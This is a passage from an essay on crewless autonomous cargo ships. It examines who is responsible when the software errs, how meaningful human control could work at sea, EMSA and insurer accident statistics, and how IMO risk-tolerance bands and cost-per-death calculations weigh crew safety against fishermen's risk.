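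A master ashore fits this description almost perfectly. The Code makes one person responsible at every moment, and that person is likely to be watching several screens when the alarm sounds. The master could plausibly be blamed even in the invented collision, where the useful questions are about lenses and training data. Owners and developers also benefit if an investigation stops at the master, because it never reaches them. Naming a master keeps someone in charge, but it becomes unjust if prosecutors treat being named as proof of fault.

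### Would more human control close the gap?

A popular answer is *meaningful human control*, the requirement that people understand and influence a system enough to answer for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, think that it is the only answer to responsibility gaps developed so far, and that it can't work in some uses at sea.

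They set two conditions for it. The operator must be significantly involved in the decisions, and must know enough to judge them. An operator who approves decisions without being able to assess them is only a rubber stamp. Even experts tend to give a machine's output too much weight against their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias. Involving a person in the decisions therefore doesn't guarantee that the person controls them.

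The sea also makes supervision difficult. Radio waves hardly travel under water, sound signals arrive late, and cables are short, so nobody can supervise every decision an underwater vehicle makes. For surface ships, Albrecht and colleagues point to limited bandwidth and the physical cues that an operator ashore misses. Better satellite links have eased the bandwidth problem, but they don't replace those cues or give the operator more time.

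Albrecht and colleagues' deeper objection is that meaningful human control is incompatible with the highest levels of autonomy. Owners want autonomous systems because they act faster than people, or in places where people shouldn't be. Requiring a person to approve each decision removes the speed advantage, and a person who keeps up by approving everything no longer has meaningful control. Albrecht and colleagues therefore think designers should build tools that help a human decide where a responsibility gap would be unacceptable, as it may be with weapons. They see little ethical reason to insist on meaningful human control when the stakes are more ordinary and a ship is demonstrably safe.

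Much depends on how "meaningful human control" is defined. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers of technology, proposed a looser definition in 2018. A system meets it if it responds to the reasons that matter to people, and if somebody involved in its design or use understands what it can do and accepts their own moral role in it. A ship could qualify with nobody watching it, provided that its designers had considered small boats and a named person had approved the result. The definition can therefore apply to a fast, autonomous ship, but it uses "control" in a much weaker sense, and a fisherman's family may not regard an engineer's signature on an old test report as human control.

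Crewless cargo ships fall between the weapons and the harmless cases. They aren't built to hurt anyone, but they can kill people, most of whom never agreed to the risk. Albrecht and colleagues don't say how safe a ship must be before human control becomes dispensable, so a flag state applying their argument would have to decide that itself.

### Sharing blame, or accepting it beforehand

If no single person controlled the outcome, several people may still have contributed enough to share the blame. Porter and colleagues expect this in their example, where moral responsibility spreads across many of the companies. Sharing blame does not automatically reduce anyone's fault, and an owner who knowingly skipped the cleaning is just as careless if the software was also flawed. But it does let each party blame the others, and after the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster everybody's share was too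 small to convict the company.

People can also agree to answer for a system before anything goes wrong. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener has argued that a person can choose to take responsibility for harm an AI system causes, even without being at fault. Shipping has a long tradition of this. Masters answer for what happens while their officers are on watch, and owners insure one another against collisions through mutual clubs. An owner could declare in advance that it will treat every error by its software as its own, pay without disputing fault, explain publicly what happened, and apologise.

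A person who accepts responsibility in this way can promise to pay or to explain, but cannot promise to be guilty, and it would be wrong to jail a volunteer for a harm that he neither caused nor could have prevented. A master who signs such a promise because the alternative is unemployment has not really accepted anything. The promise means more from the owner, who profits from the ship, can change the software and can afford the insurance. Flag states could ask owners for it when they issue the certificate.

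### Fewer deaths and nobody to blame

It may be worth accepting some deaths for which nobody can be blamed if fewer people die overall. Suppose crewed ships on a busy route kill ten people a year, and an officer is clearly to blame for eight of the deaths. Suppose autonomous ships would kill five, with nobody to blame for four. A government that kept the crewed ships for the sake of accountability would let five more people die each year so that courts could punish someone for most of the deaths, which would be hard to justify to the families of those five.

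John Danaher, a legal philosopher, goes further and argues that such gaps can sometimes be welcome. Some choices are so terrible that people feel guilty for life whichever option they pick. A master who has to hit either a fishing boat or a crowded pier would be spared that guilt if software made the choice. The argument has some merit, but a system could also spare people guilt they ought to feel, such as guilt for testing the software too little.

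The arithmetic leaves out the fact that blame makes people careful. If owners and developers learn that nobody answers for software errors, they will spend less on preventing them, and the five deaths may become seven or eight. A government that accepts a gap in blame therefore needs another way to keep them careful. Compulsory payment helps, because a company that pays for every death has a reason to prevent the next one. Withdrawing the certificate of every ship that runs the same faulty version would probably frighten a developer more than the trial of one master would.

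Money doesn't meet every need of the bereaved. Many also want to know what happened and to hear someone admit that it was wrong. Software can't make that admission, but a company that has kept its records can at least give a true account of the collision. Some families don't get one from an officer who is frightened and acting on a lawyer's advice.

The argument also assumes that autonomous ships would kill fewer people. If they killed ten, the same as crewed ships, the owners would save on wages and the victims' families would lose the chance to hold anyone to account. Accepting the gap in accountability would then be a bad bargain, made by people other than the fishing crews at risk.

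## How safe are ships with human crews, and which accidents could automation prevent?

Autonomous ships will save lives only if they kill fewer people than crewed ships do. Nobody keeps a complete worldwide count of deaths on crewed ships, and the best public figures are European. EMSA's *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2025* (2025) covers accidents involving ships registered in the European Union, Norway or Iceland, accidents in those countries' waters, and a few others in which those countries had a substantial interest. From 2015 to 2024 these countries reported 26,751 accidents and incidents, which killed 609 people and destroyed 187 ships. Yearly deaths fell from 106 in 2015 to 37 in 2024.

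### Who dies, and how

About 527 of the 609 dead were crew, 33 were passengers and 49 were others, such as dock workers and pilots. EMSA doesn't list people on other vessels separately, so a fisherman who drowns when a freighter hits his boat counts as crew, as does a seafarer who falls into the freighter's hold. Taking the crew off the freighter would protect the seafarer but not the fisherman.

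Roughly half of the deaths, and perhaps as many as 58 per cent, happened in accidents that hurt people without damaging a ship. EMSA lists 352 such deaths. Falls, including falls overboard, killed 166 of these people, or 47 per cent (EMSA misprints the figure as 57.2 per cent). Another 47 died in accidents such as getting caught by moving equipment, and 33 died from leaks, spills or fumes. Navigation software would have prevented almost none of these deaths.

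In accidents to the ship itself, collisions account for 34 per cent of the listed deaths, flooding or foundering for 24 per cent, and capsizing or listing for 18 per cent. EMSA can list the same death more than once, for example when a collision floods a boat and then capsizes it, so these percentages can't be converted into numbers of people. Still, collisions, which software is meant to prevent, account for the most listed deaths of any kind of ship accident in the European data.

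Fishing vessels made up 60 per cent of the ships lost. The MASS Code covers cargo ships, so even a perfect autonomous cargo fleet would prevent few of those losses, except those caused by cargo ships hitting fishing vessels.

### From counts to rates

Ship losses need to be compared with the number of ships in service. This is easiest for bulk carriers, which carry loose cargo such as ore and grain. Intercargo, an association of bulk carrier owners, reports that 17 bulk carriers of at least 10,000 deadweight tonnes were lost between 2016 and 2025 and that 71 seafarers died with them, according to gCaptain's *Bulk Carrier Losses Keep Falling, But INTERCARGO Warns New Risks Are Emerging*. The fleet grew from 10,400 ships in 2013 to 13,669, according to The Maritime Executive's *Bulker Casualties Decline While Liquefaction and Flooding Remain Key Risks* (2026).

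A fleet averaging about 12,000 ships over ten years adds up to 120,000 ship-years, where a ship-year is one ship in service for one year. One ship was lost for every 7,000 ship-years, and about six people died in these losses for every 10,000 ship-years. With 20 people aboard each ship, a person who spent a whole year at sea had about a 1 in 34,000 chance of dying in the loss of the ship. This excludes deaths in work accidents.

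The insurer Allianz counts total losses of all kinds of ships over 100 gross tonnage, including ferries, tugs and fishing vessels. It recorded 43 in 2025 and 905 since 2016, according to MarineLink's *By the Numbers* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *2025 Claims Data Shows That Shipping Has Come a Long Way* (2026) gives 127 for 2016. If the world had very roughly 100,000 ships of that size in 2016 and has 120,000 now, the yearly rate has fallen from about 13 losses per 10,000 ships to fewer than 4.

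Suppose a company runs 1,000 autonomous bulk carriers for ten years and loses two of them, which is two losses in 10,000 ship-years. Leaving chance aside, whether that is a good record depends on the comparison:

| Comparison group | Ships lost per 10,000 ship-years | Autonomous fleet's losses |
|---|---|---|
| All ships, 2016 | about 13 | About a sixth as many |
| All ships, average of 2021–2025 | about 6 | About a third as many |
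| All ships, 2025 | about 3.6 | A little over half as many |
| Bulk carriers, 2016–2025 | about 1.4 | About 40 per cent more |

The company's press release would presumably use the first or second row. The last row is the fairest because it compares bulk carriers with bulk carriers, but even it may overstate the benefit of automation. Intercargo found that most of the bulk carriers lost by running aground were 15 to 19 years old. Autonomous ships will mostly be new, and a new ship should be safer than an old one even if its software adds nothing.

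A fair comparison of autonomous and crewed ships also has to cover the same waters. More than half of the accidents and incidents in EMSA's data happened in ports and other internal waters. An autonomous ship approved only for the open ocean would avoid those places or have a crew there, so its record would look better than that of a crewed ship that docks twice a week.

### Why the benchmark is uncertain

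Ship losses are hard to hide, but lesser accidents often go unreported. EMSA divides reports into casualties, which did harm, and marine incidents, which endangered a ship or its people but did no harm. It expects more incidents than casualties, since most dangerous events end without harm, but incidents make up only 15.5 per cent of its reports, or about one for every five or six casualties. In Britain, 596 of the 880 reports on merchant vessels in 2025 were incidents, according to SAFETY4SEA's *UK MAIB annual data 2025*, or about two for every casualty. British crews are unlikely to have had eleven times as many close calls per accident as the crews in EMSA's data, so the gap must come mostly from reporting habits.

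Fishing vessels show the same problem. EMSA's figures give them the lowest rate of reported accidents and incidents, about 63 a year per 1,000 ships, against 147 for cargo ships and 247 for passenger ships. But about one in 45 of the fishing vessels in the reports was lost, compared with about one in 320 of all the other ships. Part of the difference is that fishing is dangerous work in small boats. The rest probably comes from skippers who report sinkings but not minor damage. EMSA warns that these rates can't show whether one type of ship is safer than another.

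Reported incidents and total losses are also concentrated in different regions. According to MarineLink, 44 per cent of the incidents recorded in 2025 occurred around the British Isles or in the eastern Mediterranean and Black Sea. The region around southern China, Indochina, Indonesia and the Philippines had the most total losses over ten years, with 28 per cent. A flag state that judged danger by reported incidents would therefore rank British waters among the most dangerous in the world.

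Authorities can change the safety benchmark by changing which reports they count. Australia's reported incidents fell from 5,639 in 2024 to 4,174 in 2025, but The Maritime Executive's *Australia Continues to Record High Numbers of Maritime Safety Incidents* explains that the authority had stopped counting reports of defects on most large ships. That removed about 1,272 reports, or nearly nine-tenths of the fall. Autonomous ships will create the opposite problem, because their logs could capture every close pass, and a fleet that reports everything will look worse than one whose officers choose what to report.

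The number of deaths depends on how they are counted. EMSA gives 37 for 2024, while Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, gives 15 from the same database. Eurostat's main figure covers only ships registered in the Union. It also leaves out ships that were not moving and fishing vessels shorter than 15 metres, according to Il Nautilus' *Eurostat* (2026). In 2025 the same figure rose to 22, none of them passengers, as The Brussels Times' *EU-registered ships saw 22 fatalities in 2025, deaths rise globally* reports. With numbers this small, chance alone often produces a difference of seven, and the toll was still well below the 53 deaths in 2022.

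Crew run far greater risks than passengers, but EMSA's comparison is not a sound measure of how much greater. EMSA calculates that a passenger's risk of dying was on average 11,483 times lower than a crew member's. But it divides passenger deaths by the number of passengers and crew deaths by the number of seafarers, so a two-hour ferry trip counts as much as months of work aboard.

The safety record of crewed ships, the benchmark for automation, is also improving while regulators try to measure it. Ship losses counted by Allianz fell by 37 per cent between 2016–2020 and 2021–2025, from an average of about 111 a year to about 70. If that pace continued, the average would be about 28 in the early 2030s, when the mandatory code should take effect. A ship only as safe as the crewed fleet of 2021–2025 would then be about two and a half times as likely to be lost as the average ship. Figures for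 past years also change. EMSA published its *Annual Overview of Marine Casualties and Incidents 2026* (2026) in October, and totals for earlier years differ from one edition to the next because countries add and correct old cases.

### Where "75 to 96 per cent" comes from

Advocates of autonomous ships usually begin their case with human error. Arnaoot (2025), in *Navigating the Uncharted Waters*, expects the ships to reduce accidents significantly, mainly because human error is the leading factor in most of them. The most often quoted figure is that human error causes 75 to 96 per cent of marine accidents.

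Anita Rothblum, a researcher at the US Coast Guard, wrote in a paper around 2000 that human error caused 75 to 96 per cent of marine accidents, "at least in part". People who repeat the range often leave out that qualification. She had collected the figures from several studies, mostly from the early 1990s, which each covered a different kind of accident. The 75 per cent applied to fires and to ships hitting fixed objects, and the highest figures, 89 to 96 per cent, applied to collisions.

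One study Rothblum described, by the Dutch psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Jop Groeneweg, found between 7 and 58 causes for each of 100 accidents. Human error contributed to 96 of the accidents, usually through several mistakes by more than one person. With that many causes per accident, it would be surprising if none were human. Rothblum concluded that ships had equipment, procedures and working hours that didn't suit people, and she wanted designers to fix that, but her numbers are now used to argue for removing the people.

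EMSA's data yield at least three different percentages:

- Gezer and colleagues take from them that 54.2 per cent of the accidents investigated between 2015 and 2024 involved at least one human action.
- Human actions make up 57.7 per cent of all the separate events that led to accidents.
- What EMSA calls the human element influenced 78.8 per cent of the contributing factors behind those events. EMSA's summary wrongly presents this last figure as a share of accidents.

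The broadest percentage is the least useful for judging automation, because EMSA's category of human behaviour includes maintenance, ship design and the company's equipment purchases. If an owner bought bad navigation software and the ship hit a rock with nobody aboard, the accident would still count towards the human element. Autonomous ships could therefore eliminate crew errors while the human share of accidents stayed high, since people would still design, maintain and supervise them.

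The figures also come from a sample skewed toward serious accidents. Investigators looked into 1,123 of the 26,751 cases, about 4 per cent, and more than half of those investigated were in the most serious class. Nobody knows whether officers' mistakes matter as much in the small accidents that make up most of the record.

The container ship *Dali* shows how loose the label "human error" is. In March 2024 the ship lost electrical power while leaving Baltimore and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six men who were repairing the road. Investigators traced the first blackout to a badly fitted wire. The bad fitting was a human error, but neither a person nor a computer could have steered the ship without power. The pilot on board radioed a warning that gave police time to stop traffic from driving onto the bridge, which probably saved lives.

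### The accidents that crews prevent

Accident investigators hardly ever see the dangerous situations that crews resolve safely. Suppose ships on one route get into 1,000 dangerous situations a year. The crews resolve 990, ten end in accidents, and an officer's mistake contributed to eight of those ten. Software that never made those eight mistakes could cut accidents by 80 per cent, but only if it also resolved the other 990 situations. If it failed in 1 per cent of them, it would cause about ten new accidents, and the route would have about twelve a year instead of ten. It would reduce accidents only if it failed in fewer than eight of the 990.

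The figure of 990 is invented, and nobody has measured the real number. But accident records give some sense of what crews repair. Loss of propulsion is the most common ship accident in EMSA's data, with about 4,900 cases in ten years. Over the same period, 3,923 ships needed a tow for any reason, so at least about 1,000 of the ships that lost propulsion did not need one. Some of these probably waited at anchor for a technician, but engineers on board presumably restarted many of the others.

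On a crewless ship, designers would have to replace the crew's ability to make repairs with spare machinery. This would be demanding, since Allianz attributes 1,505 of the 2,818 incidents it recorded in 2025, about 53 per cent, to damaged or failed machinery. Electric ships with few moving parts would make it easier, which is one reason short routes such as *Yara Birkeland*'s suit crewless operation better than an ocean crossing on a diesel engine.

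### What a crewless ship would have avoided

A more direct way to estimate the benefit is to study past accidents. In 2017, Krzysztof Wróbel, Jakub Montewka and Pentti Kujala went through 100 accident reports and asked whether each accident would have happened to a crewless ship and, if so, whether it would have ended differently. They expected fewer collisions and groundings, but worse outcomes when a ship caught fire or its structure failed, since nobody would be aboard to limit the damage. Gezer and colleagues still describe the trade-off this way.

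The method has two weaknesses. The analysts had to imagine how software that didn't exist would have behaved, and it is easy to assume that it would have worked. Accident reports also can't include accidents that only an autonomous ship would have, such as those caused by software misidentifying a raft or by a lost data link. The study's finding about whether the risks would rise or fall is therefore more believable than any percentage derived from it.

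The bulk carrier losses allow a similar exercise with fewer assumptions. Groundings were the most common cause, accounting for 7 of the 17 losses, and navigation software might have prevented several. But cargo liquefaction killed 37 of the 71 seafarers who died, and flooding killed the other 34, so the groundings killed nobody if Intercargo assigns each ship to one cause. *Liquefaction* happens when damp ore, shaken by the engine and the waves, starts to flow and shifts to one side, which can capsize a ship in minutes. Navigation software can't detect that a shipper has understated the moisture in a cargo of nickel ore.

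Software on the bridge would have saved bulk carriers. Removing the crew would have saved lives, because a crewless ship would have lost the same wet cargo but nobody would have drowned. An unmanned bridge of the kind Polaris Shipping is studying would have done little for these 71 people, because the crew stays on board.

Ten years and 17 ships are too small a sample for firm conclusions, and a single sinking can change the results. The *Devon Bay* sank with a cargo of nickel ore in early 2026, after the period Intercargo counted, leaving two dead and four missing. Intercargo also left out five bulk carriers that missiles, drones or uncrewed boats destroyed in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden, in attacks that killed eight seafarers. Better navigation wouldn't have saved those ships either, though no seafarers would have died if the ships had been uncrewed.

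The table separates the effect of the software from the effect of having nobody aboard. The last two columns are judgements, not measurements.

| Accident | How much it matters now | Effect of navigation software | Effect of an empty ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls and other work accidents | Roughly half of deaths in EMSA's data | Almost none | Prevents nearly all, except among harbour crews and repair teams |
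| Collision | A third of deaths listed for ship accidents | Probably fewer | Protects the ship's own crew but not people on the other vessel |
| Grounding | 7 of 17 bulk carriers lost | Probably fewer | Nobody aboard to stop a leak |
| Flooding or capsizing | About 42 per cent of deaths listed for ship accidents | Little, apart from avoiding bad weather | Protects the crew, but the ship is more likely to sink |
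| Fire | 218 fires and explosions worldwide in 2025 | Almost none | Protects the crew, but the fire may burn longer |
| Machinery failure | 53 per cent of incidents worldwide in 2025 | Almost none | Nobody aboard to make repairs |

The case for software is strongest for collisions. The master of *Solong* was alone on the bridge when his ship hit a tanker at anchor, and a system that checked the radar continuously would very probably have raised the alarm or turned in time. Collisions are also the only category in which the main beneficiaries could be people on other vessels. Removing a ship's crew does not in itself make those people safer, and they could be seriously harmed if the software navigates worse than an officer.

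Most of the recurring problems in accident reports don't involve navigation. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Shares Hard Lessons From Dali, Grande Costa D'Avorio, Titan and More* lists twelve lessons that the US National Transportation Safety Board drew from 49 investigations. At most four concern navigation: voyage planning, the pull on a ship close to a channel bank, strong currents and heavy weather, and fatigue or distraction. The others include maintenance, watertightness, lithium-ion batteries, loss of power and containing fires. Software doesn't get tired, so automation would directly address one of the twelve, though a remote operator working at night could still be tired.

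### Fires and floods with nobody aboard

Fire is the clearest case in which removing the crew would both help and harm safety. Crews find fires by smell, close doors, cool the surrounding steel and put out small blazes before they spread. They also start some fires, in galleys and cabins. Before flooding an engine room with carbon dioxide, an officer must make sure that everyone is out, because the gas kills people. On a ship with no one aboard, an automated system could release it within seconds of detecting a fire. The gas works well in a sealed engine room but much less well among thousands of containers on an open deck.

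If extinguishing gas doesn't put out a fire on a ship, somebody has to go aboard. Two firefighters from ashore died and six were hurt in the fire on the car and container carrier *Grande Costa D'Avorio*, and another nine were hurt on the car carrier *Höegh Xiamen* in 2020. The Safety Board found that fire departments serving ports need training in fighting ship fires. A burning crewless ship in port could be more dangerous for them than a crewed one, because nobody aboard could show them where the fire started and which doors to shut. A flag state could require the owner of a crewless ship to keep a trained boarding team near each port the ship uses.

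Flooding is similar, but slower. A crew member on a round may notice a few centimetres of unexpected water, and a cheap sensor could do the same if it works and is in the right place. But a crew can also shore up a hatch or rig a portable pump, whereas a remote operator can use only the valves and pumps that the designers connected. A small leak is therefore more likely to sink an uncrewed ship, and possibly to pollute beaches, even though no crew are at risk.

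### A crewed ship with the same software

All of these comparisons set an autonomous ship against crewed ships as they have been. But software can prevent much of the same harm with an officer still on the bridge. Allianz credits part of the fall in losses to technology such as electronic charts, which warn a crew when the ship is heading for shallow water. A collision-avoidance system could likewise wake an officer who has dozed off, and the officer could still look through the window at whatever the cameras failed to identify.

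If a crewed ship with navigation software gained most of the software's safety benefit and its crew could still make repairs, the safety argument for an empty bridge would be much weaker. The argument for an empty ship would still hold, because only removing the crew ends their exposure to falls, fumes and drowning. Combining crew and software may also bring less benefit than hoped, since officers who trust a system tend to stop checking it. HD Hyundai already fits its navigation support system to new ships as standard, so insurers could compare those ships' collisions and groundings with those of sister ships of the same age and trade without it.

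## How much risk from autonomous ships should society tolerate?

Regulators can compare autonomous ships with the safety record of crewed ships, but they still have to decide how safe autonomous ships must be. In the MASS Code, IMO aims for the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". A government could instead require autonomous ships to be strictly safer than crewed ones, or as safe as ships with the best crews. It could make owners reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or set a fixed yearly limit on any one person's chance of being killed. The same ship can meet one of these standards and fail another, mostly because the standards differ in how they treat the people aboard and the people in nearby boats.

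### What "expected of a conventional ship" could mean

The best argument for IMO's standard is that people already live with the risks of conventional ships. If a new ship adds no danger, fishermen and coastal towns are no worse off, and it would be odd to ban it while more dangerous crewed ships keep sailing. The standard also fits SOLAS, which has long let flag states accept unusual equipment if it is at least as effective as the equipment in the rules. A stricter test might create unintended barriers to new technology, and avoiding these is one of the Code's stated objectives.

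The word "expected" is ambiguous, though, because it can refer to what the rules require or to what crewed ships achieve. The rules require every officer to stay awake on watch, but accident reports show that some fall asleep. Under the first standard, software has to match an officer who always keeps a proper lookout, while under the second it may miss as many boats as real officers do, including those missed because an officer was asleep.

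It also matters whether the comparison covers the whole ship or each function. IMO describes the Code as "addressing matters at the functional level", which suggests that autonomous navigation should be at least as safe as navigation by officers. But a flag state could compare total deaths instead, letting the lives saved by removing the crew offset worse navigation. Another objective in the Code, that all ships should "safely coexist without impeding or negatively impacting each other", counts against that reading, because a fishing crew would reasonably call a higher chance of being run down a negative impact.

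The IMO defines intolerable risk as "a level of risk that would neither be negligible nor tolerable". This divides risk into three bands without setting the boundaries between them, so it doesn't help decide how much risk society should tolerate.

### The three bands, with numbers

Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out these bands in the late 1980s for nuclear power stations. Risk in the top band is intolerable, whatever the benefit. Risk in the bottom band is so small that nobody needs to work on reducing it further. In between, a risk is tolerable only if it is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

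IMO uses the same bands in Formal Safety Assessment, its method for weighing the benefits of a new safety rule against the costs. According to IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment*, the method was partly a response to the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, which killed 167 people. Its guidelines, unlike the Code, give limits for the yearly chance that one person dies:

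| Person at risk | Intolerable above | Target for new ships | Negligible below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew member | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Passenger | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Member of the public ashore | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The upper limit for crew is generous, because a seafarer who faced a 1 in 1,000 risk of death every year for 30 years would have about a 3 per cent chance of being killed at work. Limits for passengers and the public are ten times stricter because crew members chose the job, trained for it and are paid for it.

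The table has no row for fishermen or people on yachts. Fishermen are crew members, but not on the ship that endangers them, and people on yachts are members of the public, but not ashore. Whoever applies the limits to an autonomous ship has to choose a row for them, and the choice changes the limit tenfold.

IMO wrote these limits for crewed ships, and nobody seems to have used the method to check whether they suit uncrewed ones. In *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026), the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members inspect and certify most of the world's merchant fleet, lists the assessments that governments and industry bodies have submitted to IMO. The list includes studies of bulk carriers, cruise ships, gas carriers and helicopter landing areas, but none of autonomous ships. It dates from February, three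 months before IMO adopted the Code.

### A ship that kills fewer people and endangers more bystanders

Suppose a cargo ship has a crew of 20, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying aboard in a year. That makes 0.002 expected deaths a year among the crew, or one every 500 years. The ship also causes 0.0005 expected deaths a year among other people, such as fishermen whose boats it hits. The owner then replaces the crew with software that navigates less safely than the officers did, which doubles the risk to others.

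| Expected deaths per ship per year | Crewed ship | No crew, twice the risk to others | No crew, five times the risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the crew | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| Among other people | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0025 |
| Total | 0.0025 | 0.001 | 0.0025 |

Over ten years, 1,000 such ships would kill 20 of their own seafarers and 5 other people if crewed, and 10 other people if uncrewed. Total deaths would fall by 60 per cent, but deaths among other people would double. If a flag state required only that the total be no higher, the owner could make an uncrewed ship five times as dangerous to people outside it as a crewed one.

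The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out harbour crews and repair teams. The risk to people on other vessels is poorly known, because the European accident figures don't list them separately. But the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. Most people who die on merchant ships are crew, so a ship without crew could be much less safe in other ways without increasing total deaths.

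### One fishing ground

Averages per ship also don't show how much risk particular people face. The guidelines calculate an individual's risk by multiplying the accident's frequency, the person's likelihood of dying in it, and the share of time the person is exposed. IACS's *Editorial changes to the Revised FSA Guidelines* (2024) reproduces the formula.

Suppose 100 of the ships in the example pass through one fishing ground, where 200 boats work with three people on each, and all the deaths among people not on the ships happen there. Together, the ships hit a boat about once in ten years with crews and once in five without. On average, one person dies for every two boats hit. For someone who goes out on every trip, the yearly chance of being hit by a crewless ship is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of dying in the collision is 1 in 6, so the yearly risk of death is 1 in 6,000. With crewed ships,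 it is 1 in 12,000. Someone who goes on half the trips faces half the risk.

If the fishermen count as members of the public, the change takes their risk past the intolerable limit of 1 in 10,000, but if they count as crew, their risk is well inside the tolerable band both before and after the change.

A flag state certifies ships one at a time, and each uncrewed ship adds only 1 in 600,000 to a fisherman's yearly risk, which easily meets even the target for new ships. But a hundred flag states could each approve one such ship and together expose the people on the fishing ground to an intolerable risk. A numerical limit protects them only if somebody adds up the risk from all the ships, and in most waters the authority that issues the certificates is not responsible for doing so.

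### Can the crew's safety pay for the fishermen's risk?

Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, argue that if a system shifts risk from some people to others, somebody must explicitly justify the shift, even if total risk falls. They compare such a shift to compulsory vaccination, which reduces deaths overall but harms a few vulnerable people.

The strongest defence of the crewless ship is that a seafarer's life matters as much as a fisherman's. A person who didn't know whether they would be born into a seafaring family in Manila or a fishing family in Norway would choose the arrangement with fewer deaths. On the fishing ground, crewless ships would spare each of 2,000 seafarers a risk of 1 in 10,000 and add a risk of 1 in 12,000 for each of 600 fishermen. More people gain than lose, and each seafarer gains slightly more than each fisherman loses, so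 the defence doesn't rest only on adding small risks together.

The fishermen don't bear the bigger change in risk, but they can object that they never agreed to theirs. The seafarers chose a dangerous job and earn a wage that partly makes up for the danger, though many would otherwise have been much poorer, which made their choice less free. The fishermen accepted the risks of fishing, which include other ships, but nobody asked them to accept more so that a shipping company could cut its wage bill. Some of the 2,000 seafarers might also have preferred to keep the job and the risk.

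People seem to treat chosen and unchosen risks differently. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the benefits of various activities with the deaths they caused, and concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. Psychologists later questioned his figure, because voluntary risks such as skiing also tend to be familiar and feel controllable, which makes them less frightening. IMO's guidelines allow crew only ten times as much risk as the public.

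Another complaint is that uncrewed ships are unfair to fishermen. Ships and fishing boats already endanger each other very unequally, but a freighter's crew could also drown in a collision. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that people should pay for the harm they cause if they impose more risk on others than others impose on them. An uncrewed ship is close to the extreme case, because it has no one aboard for a fisherman to hurt. That is a good argument for making the owner strictly liable, but a weaker one for keeping the ship in port, because the danger to the fisherman is the same whether or not anyone else shares it.

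Menon and Alexander set out two ways of being fair when reducing several risks at once. Under *fairness in improvement*, every risk falls by a similar amount. Removing the crew fails this test because it lowers the seafarers' risk but raises the fishermen's. Under *fairness in outcome*, the greatest risks are reduced first, until everyone is about equally safe. Removing the crew is defensible on this view if the seafarers face the greater risk. Once they have gone, the fishermen face the greatest remaining risk, so fairness in outcome requires the owner to reduce that risk next, even if doing so, unlike removing the crew, isn't profitable.

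### Does ALARP protect the fishermen?

Requiring risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) ought to help, because it makes owners keep improving a ship that already passes a minimum. English judges explained what "reasonably practicable" means in 1949, after part of a mine roadway collapsed and killed a timberman named Edwards. An employer has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and escapes liability only if the sacrifice would be grossly out of proportion to the risk. This standard can tighten without being rewritten, because a sensor that was too expensive ten years ago may be cheap now, whereas a standard based on comparison with conventional ships tightens only when those ships improve.

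IMO's guidelines assess a safety measure by its *gross cost of averting a fatality*, which is its cost divided by the number of deaths it prevents. They long used a figure of 3 million dollars per death, which also covered injuries and illness. Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024) proposed 8.7 million, calculated from 2019 data, and IMO approved a revised edition of the guidelines soon afterwards. Such figures in the guidelines are only illustrative, and each study is supposed to state the value it uses.

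Suppose better cameras and a second radar would cost 20,000 dollars a year for each empty ship and bring its risk to others back down to the crewed ship's level. They would prevent 0.0005 deaths a year per ship, at a cost of 40 million dollars per death prevented. That is far above either figure, so the owner could refuse to fit them and still claim that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. At 8.7 million dollars per death, the guidelines would justify spending only 4,350 dollars a year on this reduction in risk.

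The answer would reverse if a regulator considered a cost grossly disproportionate only when it was more than ten times the benefit. The owner would then have to spend up to 43,500 dollars, enough to require the cameras. The calculation also changes for software, because one developer's work can protect a whole fleet. If a 20-million-dollar improvement prevented as many deaths per ship as the cameras and was used on 1,000 ships for ten years, it would cost 2,000 dollars per ship per year, or 4 million dollars per death prevented. That is worth doing if preventing a death is valued at 8.7 million dollars, but not at 3 million. Developers should therefore face stricter demands than the owner of any single ship. The guidelines don't make this obvious, since most of their examples concern steel and equipment.

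#### When saving wages counts as safety

The guidelines also allow a *net* cost of averting a fatality, which subtracts economic benefits from the cost before dividing. Suppose removing the crew saves the owner 1 million dollars a year after paying for the remote operators. Removing the crew prevents 0.0015 deaths a year in total, so the net cost is minus 667 million dollars per death prevented. Removing the crew and fitting the better cameras prevents 0.002 deaths a year, at a net cost of minus 490 million dollars per death prevented. A lower cost ranks higher, so the method ranks the ship without the cameras first, even though it kills twice as many people.

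This happens because dividing a large saving by fewer lives gives a larger saving per life. Germany and IACS warn that analysts could misuse the net cost to push the measures they favour. They recommend calculating the gross cost first and considering how much each measure reduces risk. This advice matters more for autonomous ships than for most safety measures, which rarely save the owner a whole crew's wages.

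The extra danger from 100 crewless ships, valued at 8.7 million dollars a death, comes to about 725 dollars a year for each of the 600 fishermen. The owners could pay them ten times that and still keep more than 95 million of the 100 million dollars they save in wages. An economist might say that they should pay the fishermen and skip the cameras, which cost 2 million dollars a year to prevent harm valued at 435,000. The same 2 million could save more lives if spent on lifejackets.

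But the owners wouldn't spend the money on lifejackets, and paying the fishermen after the decision wouldn't mean they had consented to it. A fisherman might accept 725 dollars, or he might say that no sum is worth leaving his children without a father. If the people who gain can remove the extra risk for 2 per cent of their gain, it is hard to see why the fishermen should have to bear it, whatever price the guidelines put on their deaths.

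### Strictly safer, or as safe as the best crews

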